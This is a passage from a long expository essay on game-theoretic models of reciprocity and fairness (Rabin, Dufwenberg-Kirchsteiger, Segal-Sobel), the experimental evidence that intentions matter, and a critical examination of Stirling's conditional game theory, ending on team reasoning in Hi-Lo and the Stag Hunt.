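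*Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (Rabin, 1993) used this game to show that we cannot represent such feelings by assigning new utilities to the outcomes. If player 1 expects a friendly meeting at B, player 1 prefers to go there. If player 1 thinks that player 2 is going to B to spoil the evening, player 1 may be angry enough to prefer A. Player 2 goes to B in both cases, so if utility depended only on the players' actions, player 1 would have to prefer the same film in both. Rabin therefore used psychological games, which John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced in 1989 and in which utility can depend on beliefs as well as actions.

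### Rabin's kindness function

Rabin measures how kind player 2 is to player 1 by comparing the payoff that player 2 means to give player 1 with the payoffs that player 2 could have given, taking as fixed what player 2 expects player 1 to do:

kindness = (intended payoff − equitable payoff) / (highest payoff − lowest payoff)

The highest and lowest payoffs are the most and the least that player 2 could give player 1. The equitable payoff is halfway between the highest payoff and the lowest one that player 1 could receive in a Pareto-optimal outcome. The lowest payoff is restricted in this way so that player 2 gets no credit merely for avoiding an outcome that would hurt both players. Kindness ranges from −1 to 1/2, and is 0 if player 2 cannot affect player 1's payoff.

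Player 1's utility is

u₁ = x₁ + g₂ × (1 + f₁)

where x₁ is player 1's material payoff, f₁ is player 1's kindness to player 2, and g₂ is how kind player 1 believes player 2 is being. If g₂ is positive, player 1 gains utility by being kind. If it is negative, player 1 gains by being unkind. The 1 in the brackets doesn't affect player 1's choice, but it means that revenge can at best cancel out the loss from being treated badly.

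A fairness equilibrium is a combination of actions in which each player maximises this utility and is right about both what the other will do and what the other expects them to do. Because kindness stays within fixed limits while payoffs can grow, reciprocity matters less when more is at stake. Rabin thinks that most people would reject an offer of 10 cents out of $1 but accept $1 million out of $10 million.

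### The Battle of the Sexes at different stakes

If we multiply the payoffs in the Battle of the Sexes by a stake s, a player receives 3s when both go to that player's favourite film, s when both go to the other's favourite, and nothing when they go to different films.

Suppose both players expect to meet at A. Player 2 can give player 1 a payoff of 3s by going to A or nothing by going to B. Only meeting at A is Pareto optimal, so the equitable payoff is also 3s, and player 2's kindness is (3s − 3s)/3s = 0. Player 1's kindness is zero for the same reason. Each player then cares only about their own payoff and still goes to A. The same reasoning applies to B, so meeting at either place is an equilibrium at every stake.

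Now suppose that player 1 goes to A and player 2 to B, and that both expect this. Player 2 could have given player 1 a payoff of 3s but gives nothing, so player 2's kindness is −1. Player 1 has two options:

- Insisting on A gives player 1 a payoff of 0 and a kindness of −1, for a utility of 0 − 1 × (1 − 1) = 0.
- Conceding gives player 1 a payoff of s and a kindness of 0, for a utility of s − 1 × (1 + 0) = s − 1.

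When s is at most 1, insisting is at least as good as conceding for both players. The mismatch is then an equilibrium, in which each player insists because they believe the other is being unkind. When s is at most 1/3, there is also an equilibrium in which each goes to the other's favourite film and resents the other for doing so. Rabin suggests that this second mismatch is less likely. He also stresses that his results are only qualitative, because he doesn't specify how much money one unit of payoff represents.

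Sobel uses a simpler version, in which player 1's utility is x₁ + λx₂ and the altruism weight λ depends on what the players expect to happen. In his example, λ is 0.8 if they expect to meet and −0.8 if they expect to miss each other. With the payoffs used here, a player 1 who expects to meet at B values the match at 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4, compared with 1 for a selfish player, and so has a stronger reason to concede. But if player 1 expects both to insist, joining player 2 at B is worth 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.4, so player 1 stays at A. Reciprocity can therefore support concession, but it can also add a bad equilibrium in which both insist. In this version, that equilibrium exists whenever λ is below −1/3 when the players expect to miss each other, and raising the stakes doesn't remove it.

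### Reciprocity in the other games

Rabin's formula gives these equilibria without randomising when we multiply all the payoffs by s:

| Game | Equilibria at every stake | Additional equilibria at low stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | Both matches | Each insists (s ≤ 1), each concedes (s ≤ 1/3) |
| With a middle option | All three matches | Each insists (s ≤ 1), other mismatches (s ≤ 1/2 or 1/3) |
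| Hi-Lo | High-High, Low-Low | One High, one Low (s ≤ 1/2) |
| Stag Hunt | Both hunt stag, both hunt hare | None |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Both defect | Both cooperate (s ≤ 1/2) |

The middle film gains no advantage, because kindness is zero whenever both players choose the same film. In Hi-Lo, suspicion can keep the players from matching even though their interests are identical. In the Stag Hunt, reciprocity gives two hare hunters no reason to switch to stag, because neither can change the other's payoff, so neither has any kindness to return.

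Reciprocity can sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When both players cooperate, each gives the other 3s, compared with an equitable payoff of 1.5s, so each has a kindness of 1/2. A player then gets a utility of 3s + 0.75 from cooperating and 4s + 0.25 from defecting, so cooperating is better when s is below 1/2. But if player 2 is forced to cooperate, player 2's kindness is zero and player 1 defects at any stake. An altruist with λ above 1/3 would cooperate even then.

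Rabin argued that simple altruism cannot make mutual cooperation and mutual defection both equilibria. This holds for the payoffs he used, 6, 4, 1 and 0, because an altruist who would cooperate with a cooperator would also cooperate with a defector. But with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, both are equilibria for altruists with λ between 1/3 and 1. Seeing some pairs cooperate and others defect in that game is therefore not evidence of reciprocity.

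Reciprocity can also remove an equilibrium in which one player concedes. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. In Rabin's version, both receive s if both swerve and −2s if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver receives 0 and the other receives 2s. If the drivers are selfish and don't randomise, there are two equilibria, each with one driver swerving. When s is below 1/4, the driver who is supposed to swerve would rather crash, because the other could also swerve but chooses to gain more at the first driver's expense. In the Battle of the Sexes, a player who insists on their preferred film while the other concedes is not being unkind in this sense, because both would get nothing if that player switched films.

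### When one player chooses first

Rabin's model ignores the order in which players move. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where player 2 sees player 1's choice before choosing, the model allows an equilibrium in which player 1 cooperates and player 2 plans to cooperate even if player 1 defects. In *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004) find this plan implausible because player 2 would have no reason to reward a deliberate defection. In their model, players update their beliefs about each other's kindness after every move and respond to the updated beliefs. A player's utility is their material payoff plus Y × own kindness × the other's perceived kindness, where Y is the player's sensitivity to reciprocity. Kindness is the difference between the payoff a player intends the other to receive and an equitable payoff.

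With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, player 2 always defects after a defection. After cooperation, player 2 cooperates if their Y is above 2/3, defects if it is below 1/3 and randomises in between. If player 2's Y is above 2/3, player 1 can earn 3 by cooperating and only 2 by defecting. But if player 1's Y is above 1, there is also an equilibrium in which both defect. In that equilibrium, player 1 defects because they believe that player 2 expects them to defect and intends to defect in response.

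Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's formula has a more encouraging implication for the film games. Suppose a selfish player 1 picks a film first, and player 2, whose Y is 1/2, can then join player 1 or go elsewhere. Choosing A is unkind, because player 2 would have joined player 1 at B and received 3. Even if player 1 expected player 2 to join at A, player 1's kindness would be 1 − 2 = −1. Player 2 would gain a payoff of 1 by joining player 1 there, but would lose at least 0.5 × 1 × 3 = 1.5 in utility by rewarding an unkind choice. Player 2 therefore stays away from A, and player 1 does best to choose B.

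If the middle film is available, player 2 will join player 1 there too, so player 1 chooses M and both receive 2. A selfish player 2 would have followed player 1 to A. Like a stubborn agent, the reciprocal player 2 does better because player 1 knows player 2 would refuse A.

This result also depends on a particular definition of kindness, which theorists are still revising. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2018), in *Modelling Kindness*, give several reasons to prefer their definition to Rabin's, but also correct a flaw that Isoni and Sugden found in it. Players in the 2004 model may also abandon their own plans as their beliefs change. Battigalli (2025), in *Reciprocity*, mentions a version without this inconsistency.

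### Inferring types instead of intentions

In David Levine's 1998 model, which Sobel describes, people care about what kind of person they are dealing with. Player 1's altruism weight is

λ₁ = (a₁ + w × a₂)/(1 + w)

where a₁ and a₂ are the players' basic levels of altruism and w is how much player 1 takes player 2's altruism into account. If a₁ is 0.2 and w is 1, player 1 has a λ of 0.4 towards someone with a₂ = 0.6, but −0.1 towards someone with a₂ = −0.4.

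Players do not know each other's altruism, so they infer it from behaviour. An unkind act suggests that a person is spiteful only if the person chose it, so this model also distinguishes chosen acts from forced ones. But when two strangers choose films simultaneously and only once, neither has seen the other act, so each must rely on beliefs about people in general.

In *A theory of reciprocity*, Falk and Fischbacher instead model people as caring about both intentions and outcomes. An unequal division can then seem unkind even if nobody intended it, though less unkind than a deliberate one.

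### Deriving reciprocity from axioms

Rabin and the others assume a particular formula for utility. Segal and Sobel (1999), in *Tit for Tat*, assume more generally that players have preferences over their own strategies as well as over outcomes. They give conditions under which we can represent these preferences by a weighted average of the players' utilities from outcomes, where the weight on the other player's utility depends on how that player behaves. They also assume that each player can rank the other's strategies by how nice they are, and state a condition under which the weight rises if and only if the other chooses a nicer strategy.

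The approach shows what different models of reciprocity have in common, but Sobel acknowledges that it makes few definite predictions without a theory of what determines the weight. It also raises a problem about uncertainty, which Sobel illustrates with an example from his work with Segal. A plumber may come in the morning or the afternoon, and a homeowner can wait half the day or all day. Meeting the plumber is worth 10 to the homeowner after a half-day wait and 7 after a full day, while missing the plumber is worth nothing. The plumber gets 10 if they meet.

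A selfish homeowner who thinks the plumber is equally likely to come in the morning or the afternoon waits all day, because that is worth 7, while waiting half the day has an expected value of 5. But a homeowner who thinks the plumber is tossing a coin on purpose may take offence. If the weight the homeowner puts on the plumber's payoff falls below −0.4, the homeowner prefers to wait only half the day and risk missing the plumber. If the homeowner thinks that some plumbers come in the morning and others in the afternoon, the homeowner has no reason to take offence. Reciprocal players may therefore coordinate better if they attribute uncertainty to ignorance rather than malice.

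### Evidence that intentions matter

Experimenters can separate intentions from outcomes by holding the outcomes fixed and changing who brings them about. James Cox did this in a 2004 study, which Sobel describes. Participants in one group received $10 each and could send some of it to an anonymous partner. The experimenter tripled whatever they sent, and the partner could return any amount. In another version, the experimenter imposed the same transfers, so the partners received the same sums without anyone having chosen to be generous.

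People tended to return more in the version where the sender had chosen the transfer, and the difference was largest after large transfers. If they had cared only about payoffs, they would have returned the same amounts in both versions. Gary Charness and Ernan Haruvy found a similar pattern in an experiment on wages. Workers put in more effort for higher wages when the employer set the wage, but their effort hardly varied with the wage when the experimenter or a random draw set it.

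Dhaene and Bouckaert (2007), in *Sequential Reciprocity in Two-Player, Two-Stage Games*, tested Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's theory more directly by recording what people believed and what they thought others believed. In a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma and a small ultimatum game, about 80 per cent of first movers chose what was best for their material payoff, best according to the theory, or both. Almost all of the others were kinder than the theory predicts. The 80 per cent figure is only weak support for reciprocity, because it includes people whose choices selfishness would also explain. *Sequential reciprocity in two-player, two-stage games*, the published version of the study, provides better evidence from second movers, whose behaviour matched the theory's predictions in both games.

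Not every experiment has found that intentions matter. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger cite a 1996 study by Bolton and colleagues in which only the final distribution mattered, though they list several others in which intentions and distribution both mattered, especially when people had been treated unkindly. The second movers in these experiments were reacting to something the other player had already done. These results support the prediction that people will refuse an ungenerous choice they have seen, but are weaker evidence for the hostile mismatch, where players must take offence at a choice they only expect.

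### Reputation and error

Selfish people also return favours when doing so benefits them. If two players expect to meet again many times, each may cooperate to keep the other's goodwill and punish defection to discourage it. Sobel calls this instrumental reciprocity, as opposed to intrinsic reciprocity, which is part of a person's preferences. An apparent preference for returning kindness may therefore be concern for one's reputation.

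One-shot experiments with anonymous partners are designed to exclude this explanation. A responder who rejects a low offer from someone they will never meet again cannot expect better offers from that person, and Cox's participants could not build a reputation with an anonymous partner. Sobel points out that people may still want to impress the experimenters or other participants. Malmendier and colleagues add in *Rethinking Reciprocity* that people often avoid situations where they could share, so those who share when given the chance may be responding to social pressure rather than a preference for being kind.

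Participants may also simply make mistakes. Sobel cites experiments by Thomas Palfrey and Jeffrey Prisbrey on contributions to a public good, in which error accounted for behaviour that looked altruistic. But random mistakes should be about as common whether the partner or the experimenter chooses the transfer, so they cannot easily explain why Cox's participants returned more when their partner had chosen it.

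## Conditional preferences: wanting something given what others want

Unlike reciprocal players, who respond to what others intend, agents in Stirling's conditional game theory rank outcomes depending on what other agents want, whether or not those agents mean well. *Game Theory, Conditional Preferences, and Social Influence* (Stirling and Felin, 2013) gives the example of an employee whose priorities depend on those of a manager. The employee can form his preferences before he knows what the manager wants by making a separate ranking for each outcome the manager might most prefer.

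The theory grew out of Stirling's work on satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. *Satisficing games and decision making* (Stirling, 2003) applied this idea to games. Conditional games retain it as minimum levels that an acceptable compromise must reach.

Stirling is mainly interested in designing artificial agents. In *Conditional Game Theory* (Stirling, 2011), he points out that an economist's model only approximates how people behave, while an engineer's model determines how the agents will behave. An engineer who wants the agents to take account of one another must build that into the model explicitly.

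### From individual preferences to a group score

A conjecture is an outcome that we suppose an agent most prefers. Agent 2's conditional utility, u₂(b | a), is the utility it gives to outcome b if agent 1 most prefers outcome a. An agent that no other agent influences, such as agent 1 here, has an ordinary utility, u₁(a). We can draw the agents as points in a network, with an arrow from each agent to those it influences.

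Economists who study collective choice usually follow Kenneth Arrow in assuming that people arrive with complete rankings. *Theory of Social Choice on Networks* (2016), a later book by Stirling, departs from that assumption. His theory derives a group's ranking from conditional preferences using five principles:

1. Conditioning: an agent's preferences may depend on those of other agents.
2. Endogeny: the group's ranking must come from the relations among its members. We may not impose an outside formula, such as a weighted sum of their utilities.
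3. Consistency: if we can describe the same information in more than one way, every description must lead to the same group ranking.
4. Monotonicity: if some members prefer one option and the others are indifferent, the group must not prefer the other option.
5. Acyclicity: influence never runs in a circle.

Stirling scales each agent's utilities so that none is negative and they add up to one. His aggregation theorem then says that we must combine them by multiplication:

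U(a, b) = u₁(a) × u₂(b | a)

U is the group's score when agent 1 most wants a and agent 2 most wants b. Stirling calls this score concordance, and a higher score means less conflict. For each additional agent, we multiply by another conditional utility.

The proof uses three agents. We can combine agents 1 and 2 first and then add agent 3, or combine agents 2 and 3 first and then add agent 1. To be consistent, both orders must give the same result, so the rule F for combining two numbers must satisfy F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)). Richard Cox showed in 1946 that, if F is smooth, every solution amounts to multiplication after a change of scale. Cox was deriving the laws of probability, and Stirling's formula has the same form as the rule for the probability that two events both occur.

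### Choosing a car

Stirling's main example has three agents buying a car together. Agent 1 chooses the model (convertible or sedan), agent 2 the manufacturer (domestic or foreign) and agent 3 the colour (red or green). Agent 1 has preferences about the model and manufacturer that depend on nobody else. Agent 2 cares only about the manufacturer, but its preference depends on what agent 1 wants:

| If agent 1 most wants a | Agent 1's utility | Agent 2's utility for domestic | Agent 2's utility for foreign |
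|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic convertible | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Foreign convertible | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Domestic sedan | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Foreign sedan | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Agent 3 cares only about the colour. Its preference depends on the model that agent 1 wants and the manufacturer that agent 2 wants:

| Model and manufacturer wanted | Agent 3's utility for red | Agent 3's utility for green |
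|---|---|---|
| Convertible, domestic | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Convertible, foreign | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Sedan, domestic | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sedan, foreign | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Each agent controls only one feature of the car, so Stirling adds up the scores over everything that the agents want but do not control. The result is the group welfare function, which gives each car a single score. For example, agent 1 may want a domestic or a foreign convertible. The score for a foreign green convertible is therefore 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.189. The scores for all eight cars are:

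| | Domestic red | Domestic green | Foreign red | Foreign green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convertible | 0.023 | 0.207 | 0.081 | 0.189 |
| Sedan | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.192 | 0.048 |

The domestic green convertible has the highest score. To find an agent's individual welfare function, we add up the scores of all the cars with each option the agent can choose. Agent 1 is indifferent between the models, at 0.5 each. Agent 2 slightly prefers foreign to domestic, by 0.51 to 0.49, and agent 3 prefers green to red, by 0.574 to 0.426.

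Stirling calls the group's best car a consensus choice if each agent's part of it is also that agent's own best choice. Here the group's best car is domestic but agent 2 prefers a foreign one, so the agents must negotiate.

### The compromise set

A compromise must give each agent at least its security level, which Stirling describes as the most the agent can guarantee itself whatever the others do. He sets the group's security level at the smallest individual level divided by the number of agents. He bases this on John Rawls's idea that a society cannot be better off than its least advantaged member.

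Stirling does not list the levels for the cars, but his formula gives 0.5, 0.51 and 0.574 for the agents, and therefore 0.5/3, or about 0.167, for the group. These levels reproduce his results in three steps:

- The group negotiation set contains the cars that score at least 0.167: the domestic green convertible, the foreign green convertible and the foreign red sedan.
- The individual negotiation sets contain the choices that reach each agent's own level. Agent 1 will accept either model, agent 2 only foreign and agent 3 only green. Together these allow the foreign green convertible and the foreign green sedan.
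- The compromise set contains the cars that pass both tests. The only one is the foreign green convertible.

The group's score falls slightly, from 0.207 to 0.189, but no agent has to settle for less than its favourite choice. The formula sets each agent's security level equal to its highest individual score, so each agent insists on its favourite. The foreign green convertible is therefore not a compromise in that sense.

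Stirling and Felin later used a more conventional security level, the best of an agent's worst cases over complete outcomes. This can change which car the agents buy. If each agent's utilities add up to one over all eight cars, the agents' security levels are 0.1, 0.1275 and 0.1435, and the group's is about 0.033. Every car except the domestic red convertible then passes both tests. When several cars pass, they suggest choosing the one with the highest group score, so the agents would buy the domestic green convertible.

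If no option passes both tests, the group or its members can lower their security levels gradually until one does. Stirling considers a group dysfunctional if lowering the group's level as far as possible still leaves the compromise set empty.

### How many numbers the theory needs

The car example is manageable because each agent ignores most of what it could take into account. If every agent had preferences about all eight cars and responded to everything earlier agents wanted, agent 1 would need 8 utilities, agent 2 would need 8 × 8 = 64 and agent 3 would need 8 × 64 = 512. The total is 584, compared with 4 + 8 + 8 = 20 in the simplified example. With ordinary utilities over all eight cars, the three agents would need 24.

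The number of utilities required by the full version of the theory grows very quickly. Four agents with two options each face 16 possible outcomes and would need 16 + 256 + 4,096 + 65,536 = 69,904 utilities. But when each agent is influenced by few others, the theory can need fewer utilities than an ordinary game. Suppose ten agents with two options each stand in a line, and each cares only about its own choice, given what the previous agent wants to do. They need 38 utilities, while an ordinary game with 1,024 outcomes would need 10,240. Whether the theory is practical therefore depends on how much each agent can safely ignore the others' choices and preferences.

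### The doorway

In *Conditional Game Theory as a Model for Coordinated Decision Making*, Stirling and Tummolini illustrate degrees of coordination with two agents approaching a doorway from opposite sides. They can pass if both move to their own left or both to their own right. Their wants fit together best if both want to pass on the left. They fit less well if one wants to pass on the left and the other on the right, and worse still if one wants to pass and the other wants to collide.

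Suppose agent 2 assigns a utility of 0.45 to passing on the left, 0.45 to passing on the right and 0.05 to each of the two kinds of collision. Agent 1's utility for passing on the left depends on what agent 2 wants. It is 0.8 if agent 2 also wants to pass on the left, 0.2 if agent 2 wants to pass on the right, and 0.1 if agent 2 wants the collision in which agent 1 goes left and agent 2 goes right. Multiplying each of these by agent 2's utility for the outcome it wants gives the group scores, which are 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36, 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005.

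These scores measure how well the agents' wants fit together, not whether the agents will pass each other. In both lower-scoring cases, the agents collide if each does its part in the outcome it wants.

### The five games

Suppose that player 2 in each of the five small games simply wants whatever player 1 most wants. The group's ranking is then player 1's own, and these outcomes have the highest scores:

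| Game | Outcome with the highest group score | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | Both see A | 0.75 |
| With a middle option | Both see A | 0.50 |
| Hi-Lo | Both choose High | 0.67 |
| Stag Hunt | Both hunt stag | 0.40 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Player 1 defects, player 2 cooperates | 0.44 |

The theory thus selects a single outcome in games where best replies leave several. In Hi-Lo and the Stag Hunt, it selects the better equilibrium, which altruism could not guarantee. But player 2 gets the worse film and, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, receives nothing.

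The compromise set can undo this success. In the Stag Hunt, player 1's individual score for an action is the sum of its utilities for all outcomes in which it takes that action, so comparing the scores is equivalent to testing for risk dominance. Player 1's scores are 0.6 for hare and 0.4 for stag. Player 2, who wants whatever player 1 wants, has a score of 0.7 for stag. Under Stirling's original security levels, the only compromise is for player 1 to hunt hare while player 2 hunts stag alone. The later security levels admit three of the four outcomes, and the highest-scoring of these is for both players to hunt stag.

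Partial influence can cause the same trouble in the Battle of the Sexes. Player 1's payoffs of 3, 1, 0 and 0 become utilities of 0.75 for meeting at A, 0.25 for meeting at B and 0 for each mismatch. Suppose that if player 1 most wants to meet at A, player 2 gives 0.6 to meeting there and 0.4 to meeting at B. If player 1 most wants to meet at B, player 2 wants only that. The group scores are:

| Group scores | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
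|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Player 1: B | 0 | 0.25 |

The mismatch in which each player goes to their own favourite scores 0.30, although both give it a utility of zero. The score combines player 1's wish to meet at A with player 2's wish to meet at B. Player 1's best individual choice is A, at 0.75, and player 2's is B, at 0.55. With Stirling's original levels, this mismatch is the only member of the compromise set, but with the later levels the players meet at A.

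The middle film causes a different problem. Suppose that player 2 tries to meet player 1 halfway, wanting M if player 1 most wants either A or M, and B if player 1 most wants B. The group score is then highest, at 0.5, when player 1 goes to A and player 2 goes to M, and each player's choice is also individually best. This is a consensus by Stirling's definition, but the players end up at different films. A conditional preference for compromise helps only if the other player also adjusts.

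### Indignation in the Ultimatum game

Stirling and Felin apply the theory to a small ultimatum game in which the proposer can offer either a high or a low share. The proposer assigns utility τ to the high offer and 1 − τ to the low one. In their equations, τ near 1 represents generosity, although they describe it as extreme greed.

If the proposer wants to make the high offer, the responder gives acceptance a utility of 1 and rejection 0. If the proposer wants to make the low offer, the responder gives acceptance 1 − δ and rejection δ, where δ measures how easily the responder takes offence. The group scores are:

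- τ for a high offer that the responder accepts
- 0 for a high offer that the responder rejects
- (1 − τ)(1 − δ) for a low offer that the responder accepts
- (1 − τ)δ for a low offer that the responder rejects.

With τ = 0.45 and δ = 0.8, the best outcome for the group is a high offer that the responder accepts, although the proposer prefers to make a low one. With τ = 0.3, the best outcome for the group is a low offer that the responder rejects, which scores 0.56. These are also the choices the players prefer individually, yet both receive nothing. Stirling and Felin accept that agents can fit together in conflict, as opponents do in sport or war, so a high group score does not mean that the group is well off.

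The model represents the responder's indignation but does not explain it. The utilities do not include the sizes of the two offers, so the responder is as offended by 40 per cent as by 1 per cent unless we change δ by hand. Rabin's model and the fairness models at least predict how the response changes with the offer.

### Are utilities like probabilities?

Stirling and Felin recognise that preferences are not beliefs, and that applying the rules of probability to them requires justification. The aggregation theorem justifies this only if its assumptions are reasonable.

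Scaling each agent's utilities to add up to one introduces a comparison between agents. Stirling says this scaling loses no generality, because adding a constant to all of an agent's utilities, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change its preferences. But adding a constant can still change the group's ranking.

In the partial-influence example, adding 1 to each of player 1's utilities changes them from 3, 1, 0 and 0 to 4, 2, 1 and 1. Dividing these by their sum gives 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. We also assume that if player 1 most wants a mismatch, player 2 wants only to meet at B. The score for meeting at A then falls from 0.45 to 0.30, and the score for B rises from 0.25 to 0.375. The group now prefers film B, although neither player's preferences have changed.

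We could avoid this ambiguity by always giving an agent's worst outcome a utility of zero, but that would still be a decision about how to compare the agents, because it would give each the same total utility to distribute. Using the smallest individual security level to set the group's level also requires comparing the agents.

The meaning of a conditional utility causes another difficulty. In the same example, player 1 most wants to meet at A, and player 2 prefers A by 0.6 to 0.4 when player 1 does. Player 2 should therefore prefer A by that margin after learning what player 1 wants. But the theory has player 2 prefer B overall, by 0.55 to 0.45, because it treats player 1's utility of 0.25 for B like a 25 per cent chance that player 1 most wants B.

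We can divide our belief between two hypotheses when we don't know which is true, but we know player 1's favourite. We could instead take 0.25 to measure the influence of player 1's weaker wish for B, but this would conflict with Stirling's definition of player 2's conditional utilities as responses to what player 1 most wants.

Consistency is also more demanding for influence than for belief. If we know how likely rain is, and how likely traffic is with and without rain, we can work out how likely rain is given traffic. Applied to preferences, the same calculation would imply that player 1 gives A a utility of 1 if player 2 most wants A, but only about 0.55 if player 2 most wants B, even though we assumed that player 2 does not influence player 1. Stirling and Felin require only that such a reversed description exist in principle, and they concede that it would not exist for a manager who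 would never consider an employee's opinion.

### The argument from sure loss

Stirling and Tummolini give another reason for multiplying utilities. They call an agent subjugated if, whichever outcome it most prefers, the group always scores lower than it would if the agent preferred another. They claim that subjugation is equivalent to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Since only people whose beliefs obey the laws of probability are safe from Dutch books, they conclude that agents are safe from subjugation if and only if their preferences obey the same laws.

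The "if" part is correct for an agent whom nobody influences. Under multiplication, the agent's utility for an outcome is the sum of the group's scores for that outcome over everything the others might want. If all the scores were lower for the agent's favourite than for another outcome, its utility would be lower too, so it could not be the favourite.

The "only if" part is wrong because adding the agents' utilities together also prevents subjugation, without multiplication. The sure-loss betting argument does not carry over from belief to preference, because it assumes that exactly one of two bets will win. One bet is that the agent prefers an outcome, and the other is that the group's score is lower when the agent prefers that outcome. If the agent is subjugated, both bets win.

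### When influence runs both ways

Acyclicity rules out the common case in which two people influence each other. Stirling had discussed cyclic preferences in *Theory of Social Choice on Networks*, but *Modeling Norm-Governed Communities with Conditional Games* (Ross, Stirling and Tummolini, 2024) credits a 2021 work by Ross and Stirling with extending the theory to cyclic preferences.

The solution treats mutual influence as a Markov chain, a process in which each state depends only on the one before. The agents repeatedly adjust their utilities in response to each other until the utilities stop changing. If every conditional utility is positive, for example, the utilities always settle at final values that don't depend on the starting ones.

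Let p be player 1's utility for film A and q be player 2's. Suppose that player 1 gives A a utility of 0.9 if player 2 most wants A and 0.6 if player 2 most wants B, while player 2 gives A 0.4 or 0.1 in the corresponding cases. The utilities settle when

p = 0.9q + 0.6(1 − q)

q = 0.4p + 0.1(1 − p)

The solution is p = 0.69 and q = 0.31, so the preferences stabilise with each player still preferring their own favourite. If player 2 is easier to influence, and gives A 0.9 when player 1 prefers A and 0.2 when player 1 prefers B, the solution is p = 0.84 and q = 0.78, and both prefer A. Player 2 gives way because they are more accommodating, as with unequal altruism.

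This method cannot help two players who each want exactly what the other wants. Their equations reduce to p = q, which any shared preference satisfies, so the players need another way to choose a film.

Allowing cycles can also violate the consistency principle. When player 2 is easier to influence, the group score for both players wanting A is 0.9q = 0.71 if we start from player 2's utilities, but 0.9p = 0.75 if we start from player 1's. The group's score is therefore not well defined, even though the two players' individual utilities are.

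### Norms and changing preferences

Ross and colleagues use mutual influence to explain how social norms form. They draw on Tadeusz Zawidzki's idea of mindshaping, in which people influence one another until their beliefs and preferences align. This contrasts with mindreading, where people infer attitudes that others already have.

In their simulation, four players each start with $50 and can contribute $0, $25 or $50 to a common project in every round. Each player receives half of the total contributed, and the norm is to contribute $25. In the comparison group, which follows a model by Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov, each player has a fixed sensitivity to the norm. All four follow the norm if the average contribution begins at $25 and every player is sensitive enough. Otherwise, they all play selfishly from then on.

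In the other group, mindshaping occasionally changes these sensitivities. A player who supposes that the others will comply becomes more sensitive to the norm when considering a contribution of $25, and usually less sensitive when considering other amounts. Ross and colleagues ran 100 trials of 50 rounds for each setting. When they multiplied sensitivity by 3 for $25 and by 0.5 for the other amounts, they counted 4,653 instances of compliance with mindshaping and 126 without it. When they left sensitivity unchanged for the other amounts, the counts were 147 and 105. The benefit disappeared as the multiplier for $25 fell towards 2.2.

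Mindshaping can greatly increase compliance in the model, but the researchers built in the increase in sensitivity that produces this effect. They describe the simulation as a proof of concept and do not claim that it shows how norms develop among people. They also note that mindshaping can divide a community, because pairs of people who grow more alike may become less like other pairs.

### Could an ordinary game do the same?

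Once the agents have settled their preferences, an ordinary game can represent them. Stirling and Felin acknowledge that the resulting individual utilities have the same structure as ordinary ones and that we can use them to find Nash equilibria. Ross and colleagues do this after the process of influence ends.

In the partial-influence example, player 2 ends up with utility 0.45 for meeting at A and 0.55 for meeting at B. An altruist with λ = 2/3 would value the two matches in the same ratio. Both matches are still equilibria, so conditional preferences alone have not solved the coordination problem.

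Stirling and Felin regard the group's ranking as going beyond ordinary game theory. But we could build the ranking into an ordinary game by giving both players the group scores as their utilities. Meeting at A would then be the only equilibrium in which neither player randomises. Neither approach explains why players who still have their own preferences should act on the group's ranking. Theories of team reasoning, in which players ask what they should do as a group, address that question more directly.

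Agents can also care about one another's satisfaction. *Empathetic Social Choice on Social Networks* models such interdependent utilities between neighbours in a social network. The group doesn't need a new aggregation method, because its decision reduces to an ordinary one in which some people's preferences have more weight than others'.

Conditional preferences are useful for describing how an agent's utilities should depend on what another agent wants. A designer could specify this dependence once instead of writing new utilities for every combination of partners.

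There appear to be few independent assessments of the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on game theory discusses it alongside team reasoning, but Don Ross, who wrote the entry, later worked with Stirling. Stirling and his co-authors support the theory with worked examples and a simulation, but they have not compared its predictions in the car, doorway or ultimatum examples with people's choices.

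## Reasoning as a group, and what individual social preferences cannot do

In Hi-Lo, each player gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ. Players who reason only about best replies have no conclusive argument for choosing High, and caring about each other doesn't give them one.

### Why concern for others does not solve Hi-Lo

Altruism multiplies every payoff in Hi-Lo by 1 + λ, and inequity aversion has no effect because the players' payoffs are always equal. So, as with selfish players, High is better only when the probability p that the other player chooses it is above 1/3.

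The same problem arises for any player who cares only about the two payoffs and would rather both players received 2 than 1, and 1 than nothing. If a mismatch has a utility of 0, a Low match l and a High match h, High is better when the probability p that the other player chooses High is above l/(h + l). This threshold is always between 0 and 1/2. A player who is sure that the other will choose Low should therefore choose Low, so both equilibria remain.

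Altruism does make players more willing to hunt stag in the Stag Hunt. When one hunts stag and the other hunts hare, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3, and an altruist counts the partner's loss.

In *Mutual support in games*, Colman, Körner and colleagues (2011) consider players who maximise the sum of the two payoffs. In their Stag Hunt, the hunters receive 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter receives 8 and the other nothing. They argue that maximising the sum changes nothing strategically, because both equilibria remain. But it lowers how confident a hunter must be that the other will hunt stag, from 7/8 to 3/8, before hunting stag is the better choice, which could matter a great deal to a cautious hunter.

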